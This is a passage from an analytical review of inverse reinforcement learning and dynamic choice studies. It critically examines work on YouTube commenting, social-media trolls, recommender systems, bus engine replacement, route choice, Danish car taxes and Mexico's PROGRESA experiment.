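In *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019) tested whether any utility function fits users' behaviour, rather than assuming, as Wang and colleagues do, that users optimise.

Their model comes from rational inattention, a theory of the economist Christopher Sims in which finding things out is costly, so people choose how closely to look. A person doesn't observe the situation x directly. They choose an attention strategy, which gives the probability of each impression s in each situation, and then take the action that looks best given their impression. The best strategy maximises

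average over s of [ max over a of Σ p(x|s) u(x, a) ] − C

where p(x|s) is the probability of situation x given the impression, u is the utility, and C is what the strategy costs in attention.

Suppose commenting is worth 1 on a popular video and −1 on an unpopular one, silence is worth 0, and half of all videos are popular. A viewer who doesn't check whether a video is popular averages 0 whether they comment or stay silent. A viewer who checks will comment only on the popular ones and average 0.5, before accounting for the effort of checking. Checking is worthwhile if the effort subtracts less than 0.5. If the effort subtracts more, a viewer who cares about popularity will behave the same way as one who doesn't.

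The test extends results by the economists Caplin, Dean and Martin. It needs behaviour from at least two decision problems and looks for utilities that satisfy two conditions:

- Whenever the person takes an action, no other action would have had a higher expected utility, given what they seem to have known.
- Swapping attention strategies between the decision problems would not raise the total expected utility.

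If some utilities satisfy both conditions, there is also an attention cost that makes the behaviour optimal. Usually a range of utilities passes the test.

Hoiles and colleagues applied this method to about 140,000 videos from 25,000 channels, published between 2007 and 2015. They defined two situations, based on whether a video had more than 10,000 views after one day. They defined six actions by combining a low or high number of comments after two days (under 100, or more) with a negative, neutral or positive balance of likes and dislikes. They treated everyone who interacted with a category of videos, such as gaming or news, as a single "agent". This is a strange agent, because no individual viewer decides how many comments a video gets or what its balance of likes and dislikes will be.

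The 18 categories give 153 pairs to test. The data fit the theory mainly when the attention cost could take any form. In that case 45 pairs passed, which were all the pairs among ten categories that hold 90% of the videos. Only two pairs passed when the cost had to be Shannon's measure of information, the form Sims used.

Hoiles and colleagues report that the failing pairs would have passed if the conditions were relaxed, on average, by about 0.1% of the typical size of the utilities. They conclude that commenting in all 18 categories is approximately rational. But the passing pairs had an average margin of only 0.7%, so by the same reasoning those pairs were not far from failing.

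Any behaviour also satisfies both conditions if all actions have the same utility, because no switch can then improve anything. The analysis must have excluded this trivial solution somehow, since eight categories failed, but the stated conditions don't exclude it. How demanding the test was depends on that unstated step. Running the test on randomly generated comments would show how often behaviour with no purpose passes.

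The test can't support the paper's main conclusion about preferences, which is that users prefer to comment on popular videos. The conclusion is based on the fitted utilities, which are higher for popular videos whichever action the group takes. But viewers in the model don't control whether a video is popular, so adding the same amount to the utility of every action on unpopular videos leaves both of the test's conditions unchanged.

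In the raw counts, however, comments per view fall as views rise. Hoiles and colleagues find that the number of comments grows roughly as the number of views to the power 0.88. A video with ten times the views gets about 7.6 times the comments because more people watch it, but it gets about a quarter fewer comments per view.

Hoiles and colleagues report 83% accuracy in predicting behaviour. They estimated utilities from 80% of the data and, for nine categories in each of the two situations, compared the action with the highest utility to the most typical action in the remaining data. The prediction was exactly right in 5 of the 18 cases and within two steps on the six-point scale in 15, which gives the 83%. However, always guessing action four would have been within two steps in 17 cases. The scale is also odd, because it places few comments with a positive balance (action three) next to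 many comments with a negative balance (action four).

The prediction of whether a video would have a low or high number of comments was also right in 15 of the 18 cases. Here too, a simpler rule without a utility function does better, getting 16 cases right by predicting many comments for videos with many views and few comments for the rest.

### The motives of trolls and propagandists

Three studies use inverse reinforcement learning to describe individual accounts. Luceri, Giordano and Ferrara (2020), in *Detecting Troll Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied Twitter accounts that the US Congress had linked to a Russian "troll farm" active around the 2016 election. Geissler and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Analyzing the Strategy of Propaganda using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied accounts that spread pro-Russian messages after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Yuan, Schneider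 and Rizoiu (2025), in *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for Reddit users who behave alike.

| | Trolls | Propaganda | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations | 3: retweeted, replied to, no response | 4: the same, with replies split into supporting and opposing | 12: kinds of post made or reply received, most split by agreement |
| Actions | 4: tweet, retweet, reply, nothing | The same 4 | 6: wait, start a thread, comment on a post, or reply in agreement, neutrally or in disagreement |
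| Reward | Weighted sum of 5 features | Weighted sum of 6 features | Neural network |
| Accounts | 342 trolls, 1,981 others | 1,054, of which 642 had bot scores | 662 |
| Use of the reward | Classification, then explanation | Explanation | A step towards the policy |

Luceri and colleagues fitted a separate model to each account to estimate 12 rewards, one for each pairing of situation and action. They then trained a standard classifier on these rewards to tell trolls from other users. The classifier scored a randomly chosen troll above a randomly chosen ordinary user 89.1% of the time. It caught 79.5% of the trolls and wrongly flagged about 17% of the other users.

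This shows that the rewards carry information about who runs an account, but not that they are motives, because any good summary of the account's behaviour could carry the same information. Luceri and colleagues first tried grouping accounts by their sequences of actions, and trolls turned up in every group, but that method had no labelled trolls to learn from and ignored how others responded. A fair comparison would give the same classifier a count of how often each account took each action after each response. If the counts worked as well, there would be no need to infer rewards to identify trolls.

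They then interpret the rewards as incentives. Trolls had higher rewards for tweeting whatever the response to their earlier posts, and Luceri and colleagues infer that trolls focus on spreading their content regardless of feedback. Yet the form of the reward builds in much of this result. With one weight for each kind of response and one for each kind of action, the reward is

r(s, a) = w(s) + w(a)

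Suppose an account has a weight of 1 on being retweeted and 2 on tweeting. After a retweet, tweeting has a reward of 3 and doing nothing has a reward of 1. After no response, the rewards are 2 and 0. Tweeting is better by 2 in both cases, and with any other weights the difference would still equal the weight on tweeting in both cases. The formula can't represent someone who enjoys tweeting more after a retweet, so it can't be used to find that ordinary users do and trolls don't. If an account does tweet more after being retweeted, the only possible explanation under the model is what the account expects to happen next.

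The formula also assigns a reward of zero to doing nothing after no response, for every account. The data contain no examples of this pairing because Luceri and colleagues could see accounts only when something happened. Their records keep the order of events but not the time between them, so an account that tweets every hour and one that tweets every month can look identical.

Geissler and Feuerriegel use the same kind of formula, with a discount factor of 0.9, but they study the rewards themselves, which they interpret as the propagandists' strategy. They find that accounts have high rewards for acting after being retweeted. Supporting replies give bots more incentive to act than opposing replies do, while the reverse is true for humans, which they interpret as a sign that humans engage in critical discussion.

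The weight on a supporting reply adds equally to acting and to doing nothing, so it can't make acting more attractive. At most, it means that the account likes receiving support. Even that is doubtful, because Geissler and Feuerriegel describe others' responses as exogenous, or outside the account's control. If they are, the account's choices can't reveal how much it likes them.

The labels add more uncertainty. About 71 of the 642 accounts counted as bots, but in a check, a second detection tool agreed with the first on only 62% of accounts, compared with the 50% expected from two coin tosses. Geissler and Feuerriegel point out that the tools define bots slightly differently. They also trained their reply classifier to count neutral replies as opposing, so some of the "critical discussion" may have been a response to people who weren't criticising anything.

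Two studies from 2026 continue this line of work. One of them, *Beyond Content*, applies inverse reinforcement learning and GAIL to accounts in information operations. It acknowledges that behaviour alone doesn't determine a unique reward, but relies on the maximum-entropy criterion to ensure that the inferred rewards reflect plausible motivations. The criterion can't ensure this, because it doesn't remove the ambiguity of potential shaping. The study does narrow the set of candidate rewards by letting the reward depend only on the situation, but this assumes that nobody enjoys posting for its own sake.

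*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats fraudsters as the experts whose behaviour is to be explained. It fits the reward by maximum likelihood and describes the resulting scores as encoding the fraudsters' preferences. Their ultimate motive is presumably money, so the scores are better understood as describing their tactics. That may be enough for a payment company as long as the rules fraudsters face don't change.

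### People who like to disagree

Yuan and colleagues had much more data per person, about 5.9 million interactions by 662 users, or almost 9,000 each. The users came from 15 Reddit communities, on subjects from politics to football. The researchers inferred a reward for each user, computed a policy from it, and compared users by how far their policies differed, giving more weight to the situations each user met most often.

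The users fell into five types. The 263 people in the largest group mostly commented directly on posts and only sometimes joined the discussion underneath. Another 124 were "Disagreers", who often replied with disagreement, especially to people who disagreed with them, and rarely waited for an answer. Disagreers were common in communities about news and politics, but the sample included none from the communities for memes, teenagers and the game Minecraft. Football fans and players of the video game League of Legends behaved alike, although they talked about almost entirely different things.

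This is a useful description of behaviour, and the comparison doesn't depend on picking the right reward, since rewards that lead to the same policy give the same result. But this also means the comparison can be made without inferring a reward. With 9,000 interactions and only 12 situations, Yuan and colleagues could have estimated most of each policy by counting the actions taken in each situation. Computing the policy from an inferred reward smooths the estimates for rare situations, but it requires assuming that the user optimises.

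They also make a stronger claim, that the purpose of some users seems to be to disagree with others. A policy describes how often people disagree but doesn't explain why. Some may enjoy arguing, while others may be trying to correct errors or may belong to a community where most of the replies they get are hostile. Disagreement was also measured with a language model trained on labelled comments from five communities about politics and climate, so the model may misclassify banter between football fans.

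### Inferring a "mental reward"

While these studies aim to describe users, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MTRec*, want to serve them better. The researchers observe that clicks are a poor guide to satisfaction. For example, someone may click on a news story because of its headline and then feel uncomfortable reading it. They call the private feeling that follows an action its mental reward and try to infer it from the log.

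Zhao and colleagues treat the user's history and the item on display as the situation, and a positive or negative response, such as clicking or skipping, as the action. They train a network to represent Q and derive the reward from it, much as GLADIUS does. The network gives a range of possible values instead of a single number because moods and circumstances vary. They then add a term to an ordinary recommender's training objective so that it scores items higher when the inferred reward of clicking exceeds that of skipping.

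Looking for satisfaction in the log makes some sense, because a reader who disliked a story may avoid similar stories later. A method that analyses the whole sequence can detect this avoidance, which a count of clicks would miss. But Zhao and colleagues assume that users maximise their total mental reward, so their method will count a regretted habit as satisfying.

The recommender also relies on the difference between the rewards of clicking and skipping, which potential shaping can change without affecting behaviour. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the usual remedy, an anchor action. Zhao and colleagues instead penalise large rewards, which gives the calculation a definite answer, but they offer no evidence that real feelings are consistent with this penalty.

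They concede that the mental rewards are almost impossible to evaluate directly, because nobody has the true values. Their indirect evidence is weak. On Amazon's book data, the average reward falls over the first ten steps, which they attribute to users getting tired. But the data are product reviews, so ten steps could take years.

They also find that the inferred reward for what users did is often low, and they count this as evidence of a mismatch between actions and real preferences. If it had been high, they could have said the model correctly found that people choose what they like. A low reward could also come from the model fitting the data poorly, or from an action whose benefits come later.

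Most of the other tests measure engagement, which is an odd measure of success for a method that starts from the premise that clicks can't be trusted. On the Amazon data, adding the mental reward to one popular recommender barely changed how well it ranked items (0.854 against 0.852 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), but raised an estimate of long-term engagement from 0.60 to 0.87. In a simulated version of the shopping site Taobao, adding the reward raised the click rate of one recommender from 54% to 68% and of another from 71% to 91%.

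### What 7% more viewing means

Zhao and colleagues ran the strongest test on a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users. They compared the platform's existing recommender, trained on clicks, with a version that also used the mental reward. Over seven days, average viewing time was about 7% higher with the new version.

This is better evidence than a prediction on old data because the recommender changed what people saw and people responded. It also measures something other than the clicks that both versions learned from. It shows that the inferred reward contains information about how to keep people watching, but it doesn't establish Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that overall recommendation quality improved.

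The extra minutes may be worth having, or the feed may have become harder to stop using. To tell these cases apart, the platform would need data other than viewing records, such as what users say about their time afterwards or whether they would keep the new feed if offered the old one back. A week is also too short to see whether people tire of the app and delete it.

Viewing time is hard to interpret even as a measure of interest. Chang and Montazer (2026) of Google point out in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, a paper about YouTube Shorts, that the same watch time can reflect different levels of preference when videos differ in length. Fifteen seconds is all of a 15-second video but only a quarter of a one-minute video. Using the share of the video watched doesn't solve the problem, because it favours short videos. They warn that a platform that optimises raw engagement may amplify such artefacts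 without giving users anything of value.

Their own model splits behaviour into a baseline, which depends on the video's length, the user's general habits and the session, and a remainder that they treat as preference. This makes videos easier to compare, but any baseline taken from people who are already choosing can include some of the motives behind their choices. If a user watches everything to the end because they love the whole service, or because they can't stop, the model counts that as habit rather than preference.

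Other recent systems replace one behavioural measure with another. *SaFRO* (2026), a method for short-video search, builds a satisfaction score from whether users rephrase their query and whether they come back. A rephrased query gets a score of zero. But users may rephrase because the first results gave them a better idea, or not rephrase because they have given up. *GraphRAG-IRL* (2026) infers a reward from users' interactions but, like Wang and colleagues' work, measures success by prediction, in this case by how well it picks out the next item a user liked from a set of random alternatives.

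An alternative to inferring satisfaction from behaviour is to ask people, as *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) does. The people who reply may differ from those who don't, and people can be wrong about what they enjoy. But an answer can contradict what someone's behaviour suggests, which no measure based on behaviour alone can do.

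### What a platform's log leaves out

The platform decides what people see. When Wang and colleagues rank all 17,213 businesses on Yelp, they treat a restaurant in a city the user has never visited as an option the user turned down. Zhao and colleagues avoid this mistake by including the displayed item in the situation, but the platform still chose that item, usually based on earlier clicks. A user who once clicked on a cookery video may be shown nothing but cookery for a week, and their log will then look like that of someone with a strong interest in it.

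These platform choices are part of the transition law because they determine which situation follows each action. They change whenever engineers update the recommender, so a log that covers 11 years probably mixes many versions. A reward inferred under the old recommender also has to work under the new one it helps to train, and explanations that fit the old log equally well can lead to different predictions after such a change.

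Platform records omit much of what a person does. Zhao and colleagues mention that people may skip a video because they have already seen it on another platform. Someone who stops posting may have moved to a different site. An account also may not correspond to one person. *Beyond Content* notes that people who run information operations may spread their activity over several accounts to avoid detection, so a single account's trajectory may show only part of a plan.

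The main difficulty is that nobody has a user's true cost function to compare with the inferred one. A platform could run a partial test by paying some users, chosen at random, a fixed credit for every comment and keeping everything else the same. A method that works should find that the reward for commenting has gone up in this group by the same amount in every situation, and that the other rewards haven't changed. Passing would not prove that the rest of the cost function is right, but if a method fails to find a motive the platform added itself, there is little reason to trust the other motives it infers.

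## Studies of travel, work and purchase records

Unlike most platform logs, records of work, travel and large purchases often measure what people give up in known units, such as dollars for an engine or miles of road. The analyst also knows more about the result of each action, since a rebuilt engine starts with no miles on it and a road leads to the same place for everyone.

### Harold Zurcher's buses

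Harold Zurcher managed maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month he decided for each bus whether to keep the engine or replace it. Replacing engines early is expensive, but an old engine may break down with passengers on board. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) inferred the costs behind these decisions from ten years of Zurcher's records. The main analysis covers 104 buses and 8,156 monthly decisions.

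The situation is the number of miles since the last replacement, counted in steps of 5,000. If a bus has gone x steps, the month's costs in Rust's preferred version are

keep: θx + a hidden shock

replace: R + a hidden shock

R is the cost of a replacement, and θ is how much the monthly running cost rises with each step. Running costs include maintenance, fuel, insurance and Zurcher's sense of how much goodwill the company loses when a bus breaks down. Rust had no maintenance bills or breakdown records, so he could estimate only the total. A hidden shock could be a failed part or a full workshop.

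Rust sets the running cost of a bus with a fresh engine to zero. This doesn't affect the decisions, because any fixed monthly cost is the same whether Zurcher keeps the engine or replaces it. But it means the estimates show only how much running costs rise above those of a fresh engine, not the total cost of running a bus.

He also fixes the size of the hidden shocks, so R and θ come out in arbitrary units, which the replacement price lets us convert to dollars. For the newer buses, R is 11.73 units and the average replacement cost $9,499 in Zurcher's accounts, so one unit is worth about $810. The estimate of θ is 0.0048 units, or $3.91 a month for every 5,000 miles. (Rust's text gives $3.75, which doesn't quite match his table.) A bus with 300,000 miles on its engine therefore costs about $235 a month more to run than one with a fresh engine.

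The same conversion gives the hidden shock to each option a standard deviation of about $1,040 a month, more than four times the extra running cost at 300,000 miles. Mileage matters because its effect builds up over years, but the exact month of a replacement depends mostly on things Rust couldn't see.

Engines for the newer buses cost about 25% more to replace than those for the 1975 buses, yet Zurcher replaced them 57,600 miles earlier on average. According to Rust's estimates, this is because running costs rise more slowly on the 1975 buses, by only about $1.70 per 5,000 miles, which is less than half the rate for the newer buses. This is plausible, but Rust inferred the running costs from the same replacements they are used to explain. The missing maintenance bills would have provided an independent check.

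The model also assumes that a replacement costs the same at any mileage, which makes replacement the anchor action. Suppose instead that running costs never rise, but the bill for a replacement grows from $9,499 for a fresh engine to about $13,900 at 200,000 miles and $19,400 at 300,000. A patient manager would then replace engines to avoid a larger bill later, and the record would look practically the same. This is another example of potential shaping, but unlike with a platform's log, somebody could tell the two explanations apart by looking up what the workshop charged to replace high-mileage engines.

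### A patient manager or steep costs

Rust compared a forward-looking manager, whose monthly discount factor is 0.9999, with a short-sighted one who considers only the current month. The estimates for the newer buses, converted to dollars in the same way, are as follows.

| | Forward-looking | Short-sighted |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost in model units | 11.73 | 8.30 |
| Dollars per unit | $810 | $1,145 |
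| Rise in monthly running cost per 5,000 miles | $3.91 | $126 |
| Extra monthly running cost at 300,000 miles | $235 | about $7,500 |
| Log-likelihood | −2,708.4 | −2,710.7 |

A short-sighted manager counts only one month of savings when deciding whether to replace an engine. The model can therefore explain why he ever replaces one only by assuming that old engines are enormously expensive to run.

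The fit alone only modestly favours the model of a forward-looking manager. The data are about 11 times as probable under that model for the newer buses, and about 6.5 times for the 1975 buses, where the p-value of 0.053 misses the usual 5% threshold. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, rebuilt the data for the 1975 buses from the raw files. About ten monthly observations differed, and the p-value rose to 0.078. According to the paper's replication archive, which covers all six of Rust's tests, the p-values are essentially the same as the originals.

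This modest evidence depends on the assumption that running costs rise in a straight line with mileage. When Rust allowed a different cost at every mileage, the two managers fitted the data exactly equally well. He acknowledges that the data can't identify the discount factor without an assumption about costs. Even with the straight-line assumption, the estimate of patience is imprecise, since a monthly discount factor of 0.98, which reduces the weight of a cost one year away by more than a fifth, fits about as well as 0.9999.

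The better argument against the short-sighted manager is that $7,500 a month is absurd. Rust also asked Zurcher, who said that maintenance costs rise very slowly with mileage. From several curves showing the monthly chance of replacing an engine at each mileage, Zurcher chose those that level off at 7 or 8%. The curve for the short-sighted manager climbs above 20%. People can misdescribe their own habits, but Zurcher's answers provide evidence that the log alone could not.

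### Engines at other prices

Rust then used the estimates for the 1975 buses to calculate how many engines Zurcher would buy if the price of parts changed. Prices had hardly varied, so he couldn't work this out from past purchases alone. The predictions from both models of Zurcher agree at the actual price of $4,343, but the model in which he is short-sighted predicts that his purchases would change much more at other prices.

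A simplified version without shocks shows why. In this version, a replacement engine costs R dollars, and the monthly running cost rises by s dollars for every month since the last replacement. A forward-looking manager who replaces engines every T months pays an average of about R/T + sT/2 a month, which is lowest when T = √(2R/s). A short-sighted manager waits until one month's extra running cost equals the price of an engine, so T = R/s. If the price doubles, the forward-looking manager waits 41% longer and buys 29% fewer engines, while the short-sighted manager waits twice as long and buys half as many.

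The choice between these forecasts therefore depends on a p-value of 0.053 or 0.078 and on the judgement that the short-sighted manager's costs are implausible. That judgement seems right to me, but it rules out only complete short-sightedness.

 It says little about whether his real response would lie exactly on the forward-looking curve.

Rust also tested his assumption that the hidden shocks are independent from month to month, given the mileage, and found strong evidence against it for the newer buses. Zurcher also had choices beyond the two in the model, because the company moved older buses to charter work and quieter routes. Someone who can move an old bus to lighter work has less reason to replace its engine. If the model leaves out that option, the delay in replacement may make its estimate of running costs too low.

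### What taxi drivers avoid

Road networks are well suited to inferring costs because a map shows the analyst every option and where it leads. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each road by features such as its type, speed and number of lanes, added the turns between roads, and fitted one set of 22 cost weights to all the drivers.

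Given the start and destination of a trip, the most likely route under this study's model shared an average of 78.79% of its length with the real one. People often quote this as nearly 80% accuracy in predicting routes, but the model matched at least 90% of the distance on only 53% of trips. Predicting the fastest route, using rough speeds for each kind of road, gave 72.4% and 43% on the two measures. Using the learned costs instead of travel time therefore raised the average shared distance by about six percentage points.

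*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a second paper on the same drivers, raised the shared distance to 82.6%. It added traffic reports, the time of day and a separate cost for every road segment. It also used 80% of the trips for training instead of 20%, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

That paper also compares its model with one that had no costs and predicted each turn from the turns drivers had previously made on the way to similar destinations. This second model scored only 62.5%. Few trips in the data share both a start and a destination, so it often had few examples to copy, while a cost for left turns applies to any trip. The result is evidence that costs can carry over to new situations, although the roads and the drivers stayed the same.

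Ziebart and colleagues express the penalties in seconds by assuming that drivers travel at 65 miles per hour on the interstate. Each additional road segment, for example, adds a penalty of 1.4 seconds beyond those for its other features. A penalty on small roads could reflect drivers' tastes or delays that the map's speed categories miss. Passengers may also have asked for particular routes.

### Google Maps and the gate in Nottingham

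*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applies the same idea to 110 million trips, using a reward model with 360 million parameters. It reports a 16 to 24% improvement in route quality. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) defines this as the relative increase in how often the suggested route exactly matches the one a person took.

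Google's existing method, which used travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, exactly matched 42.8% of driving trips worldwide. The new method matched 49.6%, a relative increase of 16%. The average overlap between routes rose less, from 69% to 72%. For mopeds, scooters and other two-wheelers, the improvement was 24%, but this result comes from nine test cities because worldwide data were unavailable.

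The results for driving in the nine cities help to show where the improvement came from.

| Reward model | Parameters | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | Set by hand | 42.7% |
| Weighted sum of road features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network using road features | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| Separate adjustment for each link in the network | 360 million | 49.3% |
| Neural network plus separate adjustments | 360 million | 50.3% |

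General preferences for certain kinds of road, which a weighted sum can express, account for less than three of the 7.6 points of improvement. Adjustments for individual links achieve 6.5 points by themselves. These adjustments can represent anything about a place that the features miss, from a pleasant view to a mistake in the map.

Barnes gives an example of the second kind. The map marked a road in Nottingham as private because it has a gate, so the app sent drivers on a long detour. The gate is almost never closed, and people regularly drove through it. The method accounted for this by placing a large reward on that segment. This fixed the directions, but it represented the map's error about whether the road was open as a preference for driving on it.

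The trips also came from people using the app for navigation. Some of them probably took a route because the app suggested it, so their choices reflect the old recommendations as much as their own preferences.

Potential shaping also prevents some preferences from being inferred from routes, however many trips are recorded. Suppose drivers dislike entering the city centre as much as ten extra seconds of driving, and like leaving it by the same amount. The two effects cancel on a route through the centre, and all routes that end in the centre become less appealing by the same amount. Drivers therefore choose the same routes to every destination as they would without these preferences. The taxi model excludes this possibility because its features don't distinguish roads in from roads out. Google's model can represent it, and a penalty on large adjustments determines which explanation is selected.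 The ambiguity hardly matters for giving directions, but a city can't learn from people's routes whether they would rather shop outside the centre.

For these reasons, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* is best understood as an improvement in matching routes. It acknowledges that some of the learned rewards will not reflect what users really prefer. It also suggests that people may plan the next part of a trip carefully and approximate the rest, because a model that does this had the highest accuracy. But that accuracy was 50.3%, compared with 50.1% for the standard maximum-entropy method, and such a small difference is weak evidence about how people plan.

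### The same equations with different conclusions

Transport researchers use a version of these models called recursive logit, in which a traveller chooses one road at a time. In their 2026 review, Tran and colleagues show that it shares the soft Bellman equation with dynamic discrete choice and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, but they warn that this doesn't make the results interchangeable. A policy may be enough to predict tomorrow's traffic, while a claim about what travellers value needs a normalised utility and a defensible list of options.

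That list is hard to write because nobody observes which routes a driver considered. Overlapping routes cause another problem. Suppose a motorway and a route through town take equally long, and the town route ends with a choice between two parallel streets. The basic model counts three routes and gives each a third of the trips, so it predicts that two thirds of trips go through town. If drivers actually split evenly between the motorway and the town, an analyst using this model will wrongly infer that they dislike the town. Tran and colleagues describe several corrections, including versions of recursive logit in which similar routes share some of their hidden shocks.

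They also judge evidence by which claims it can support. Accurate predictions of held-back trips show only that a model predicts well for similar people on the same network. Testing whether the model has recovered people's preferences requires an actual intervention or data for which the true preferences are known. By this standard, the taxi and Google results are evidence only about prediction. Tran and colleagues find that the field still has limited evidence from actual interventions and from applying models to new networks.

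### Trade-offs that people can read

A weighted sum of features is easy to interpret. If the weights are 0.2 for a minute of travel and 0.6 for a one-dollar toll, the driver would accept up to three extra minutes to avoid the toll. Dividing one weight by the other cancels their unknown scale, so the answer doesn't depend on how random the driver's choices are. A neural network has no single ratio of this kind, because the weight on a minute can change with the road, the hour and any other input.

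Tran and colleagues favour hybrids that keep time and money in a readable formula and use a neural network for the rest, such as differences between travellers or features of a street that are hard to list. They cite discrete-choice models that already do this within a normalised utility. The formula is trustworthy only if the network can't also capture the effects of time and money. If the network can use travel time, or something closely related to it, it may account for part of travellers' dislike of long trips. The formula's ratio between time and money would then be wrong, even if the model's predictions were excellent.

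The Google results suggest that using a readable formula sacrifices little accuracy. In the nine cities, replacing the weighted sum with a neural network raised exact matches by less than one point. The large gain came from the separate adjustments. An analyst could keep these apart from the formula and check the largest ones for map errors, as Google did in Nottingham.

### Car taxes that Denmark had not tried

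The Danish car study, *Equilibrium Trade in Automobiles* (Gillingham, Iskhakov and colleagues, 2022), goes furthest in applying recovered preferences to a policy decision. It estimates its model from nearly 39 million observations of people keeping, buying or selling cars.

The model has to cover the whole market instead of one decision-maker because a tax cut on new cars also affects the value of used ones, which changes what an owner gains by selling. Holding used-car prices fixed would repeat the mistake of forecasting each driver's route without accounting for traffic from other drivers.

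In the simulations in *Equilibrium Trade in Automobiles*, lowering the tax on new cars could by itself raise total tax revenue. Combining it with a higher fuel tax would lead people to own more and newer cars but drive less, so emissions would fall while welfare rose. A model that only counted cars would have wrongly predicted higher emissions.

The analyst can calculate the effect on welfare because prices put a gain from a newer car and a loss from more expensive fuel in the same unit. The tax itself had barely changed, so the estimates rely on other differences in what cars cost, such as those between old and new ones. The forecast assumes that people would respond to a tax cut as they respond to those differences, which may not be true. For example, buyers who choose an old car because they are short of cash may appear to care little about having a new one, and the model could then underestimate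 how many would switch if new cars became affordable.

The simulations also describe a market that has already settled. A sudden tax cut would reduce the value of the cars people already own, and those losses could lead voters to reject the reform even if almost everyone would prefer the eventual market.

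## Tests in which the circumstances changed

Nobody can check the forecast for the Danish reform because the reform has not happened. A check requires a rule change that did happen. The analyst fits a model to people who lived under the old rules, uses it to forecast behaviour under the new ones, and compares the forecast with what people did. This is the strongest test available when the true cost function cannot be observed, and a model that only copies old behaviour will usually fail it.

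A good fit to the original data is weaker evidence for a model than a correct forecast of behaviour in changed circumstances, partly because researchers revise their models until they fit. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, a review of work combining structural models with randomised experiments, Todd and Wolpin (2023) recommend fitting the model to one group in an experiment and holding back the other group's data to test its forecast. Chance decides who faces the new rules, so the two groups contain the same mix of people. Todd and Wolpin argue that a failed forecast therefore means the model is wrong, although in small groups a forecast could also fail by chance.

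Schorfheide and Wolpin (2016) make a formal argument in which a policymaker hires two modellers and rewards them for how well their models fit. Modellers who see all the data have an incentive to adjust their assumptions and overstate the fit. Hiding some of the data makes the estimates less precise, but in a numerical example the policymaker did best by showing the modellers only one of the two groups.

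### Mexico's school subsidy

In 1997 the Mexican government launched PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. It chose 320 villages at random to start early and kept another 186 as a control group. The monthly payment rose with the child's grade, from 70 pesos in third grade to 255 for a girl and 225 for a boy in ninth grade. With its other benefits, the programme added about a quarter to the average family's income.

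Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, tried to forecast the effect without data from families already receiving the money. They modelled couples with no farm business who decided each year whether to have another baby and what each child should do. Children aged 6 to 15 could go to school or stay at home, and from the age of 12 they could also work for pay. Parents valued consumption, the number of children they had, and the children's schooling and help at home. The model allowed for three hidden types of family with different tastes. The data covered 3,311 households, but included those in the treatment villages only before the payments began. The published version, Wolpin and Todd's (2006) *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, also kept post-programme data out of the estimation.

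School was free, so its price did not vary across families in the data. Todd and Wolpin used variation in children's wages instead. In their simplest illustration, a family has one child, who could earn w. The family chooses school if it values a year of school at w or more. With a subsidy of b, it chooses school if that value is at least w − b, so the subsidy has the same effect as lowering the wage by b.

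Suppose children can earn 8,000 pesos a year in one village, where 31% attend school, and 6,000 in a similar village, where 50% attend. The model then predicts that a subsidy of 2,000 pesos would raise attendance in the first village to 50%.

This works only if the villages differ in wages but not in how much families value school. Todd and Wolpin rely partly on the distance to the nearest city, which they assume affects wages but not the taste for schooling. That assumption could be wrong, because parents near a city may see more jobs for educated people and so value school more.

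### Two errors that nearly cancelled

The table compares the model with the experiment for children aged 12 to 15 in 1998, the first school year with payments. The observed figures without the subsidy come from the control villages.

| School attendance | Girls, model | Girls, observed | Boys, model | Boys, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the subsidy | 74.9% | 74.4% | 77.1% | 76.3% |
| Without the subsidy | 63.2% | 66.5% | 65.0% | 72.5% |
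| Effect of the subsidy | 11.7 points | 7.9 points | 12.1 points | 3.8 points |

Both forecasts in the first row are within a point of the truth, but the model underestimated attendance without the subsidy and overestimated the subsidy's effect. Todd and Wolpin calculate the predicted effect differently, by subtracting the observed attendance of unsubsidised children from the model's forecast with the subsidy. That gives 6.4 to 10.1 points for girls and 7.7 to 10.8 for boys, depending on the group. These figures are closer to the experimental results because the first error offsets part of the second.

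The experiment's estimate of the effect depends on the comparison used. Comparing the treatment villages before and after the payments began gives an effect of 11.5 points for girls and 6.8 for boys. Subtracting the change in the control villages over the same period reduces these to 10.3 and 3.1. The model's forecast of 11.7 for girls was therefore good. For boys, a forecast of no effect would have been closer than the model's on two of the three measures.

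The samples are small, with 223 girls and 262 boys in the treatment villages. A rough calculation puts the margin of error on the gap between treatment and control villages at eight or nine points either way, even ignoring that children in the same village tend to behave alike. So chance could just about explain the forecast's error for boys. Todd and Wolpin add that in the full sample, which includes families with farms, the effect on boys was larger and similar to the effect on girls. The margin of error also makes the forecast's success for girls less impressive, because much worse forecasts would have been compatible with the data too.

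The model's forecasts were least accurate for children aged 13 to 15 who had finished primary school but were behind for their age. It forecast that 58.7% of these girls and 66.7% of these boys would attend school, but 51.5% and 58.3% did. These groups were even smaller, with 66 girls and 96 boys.

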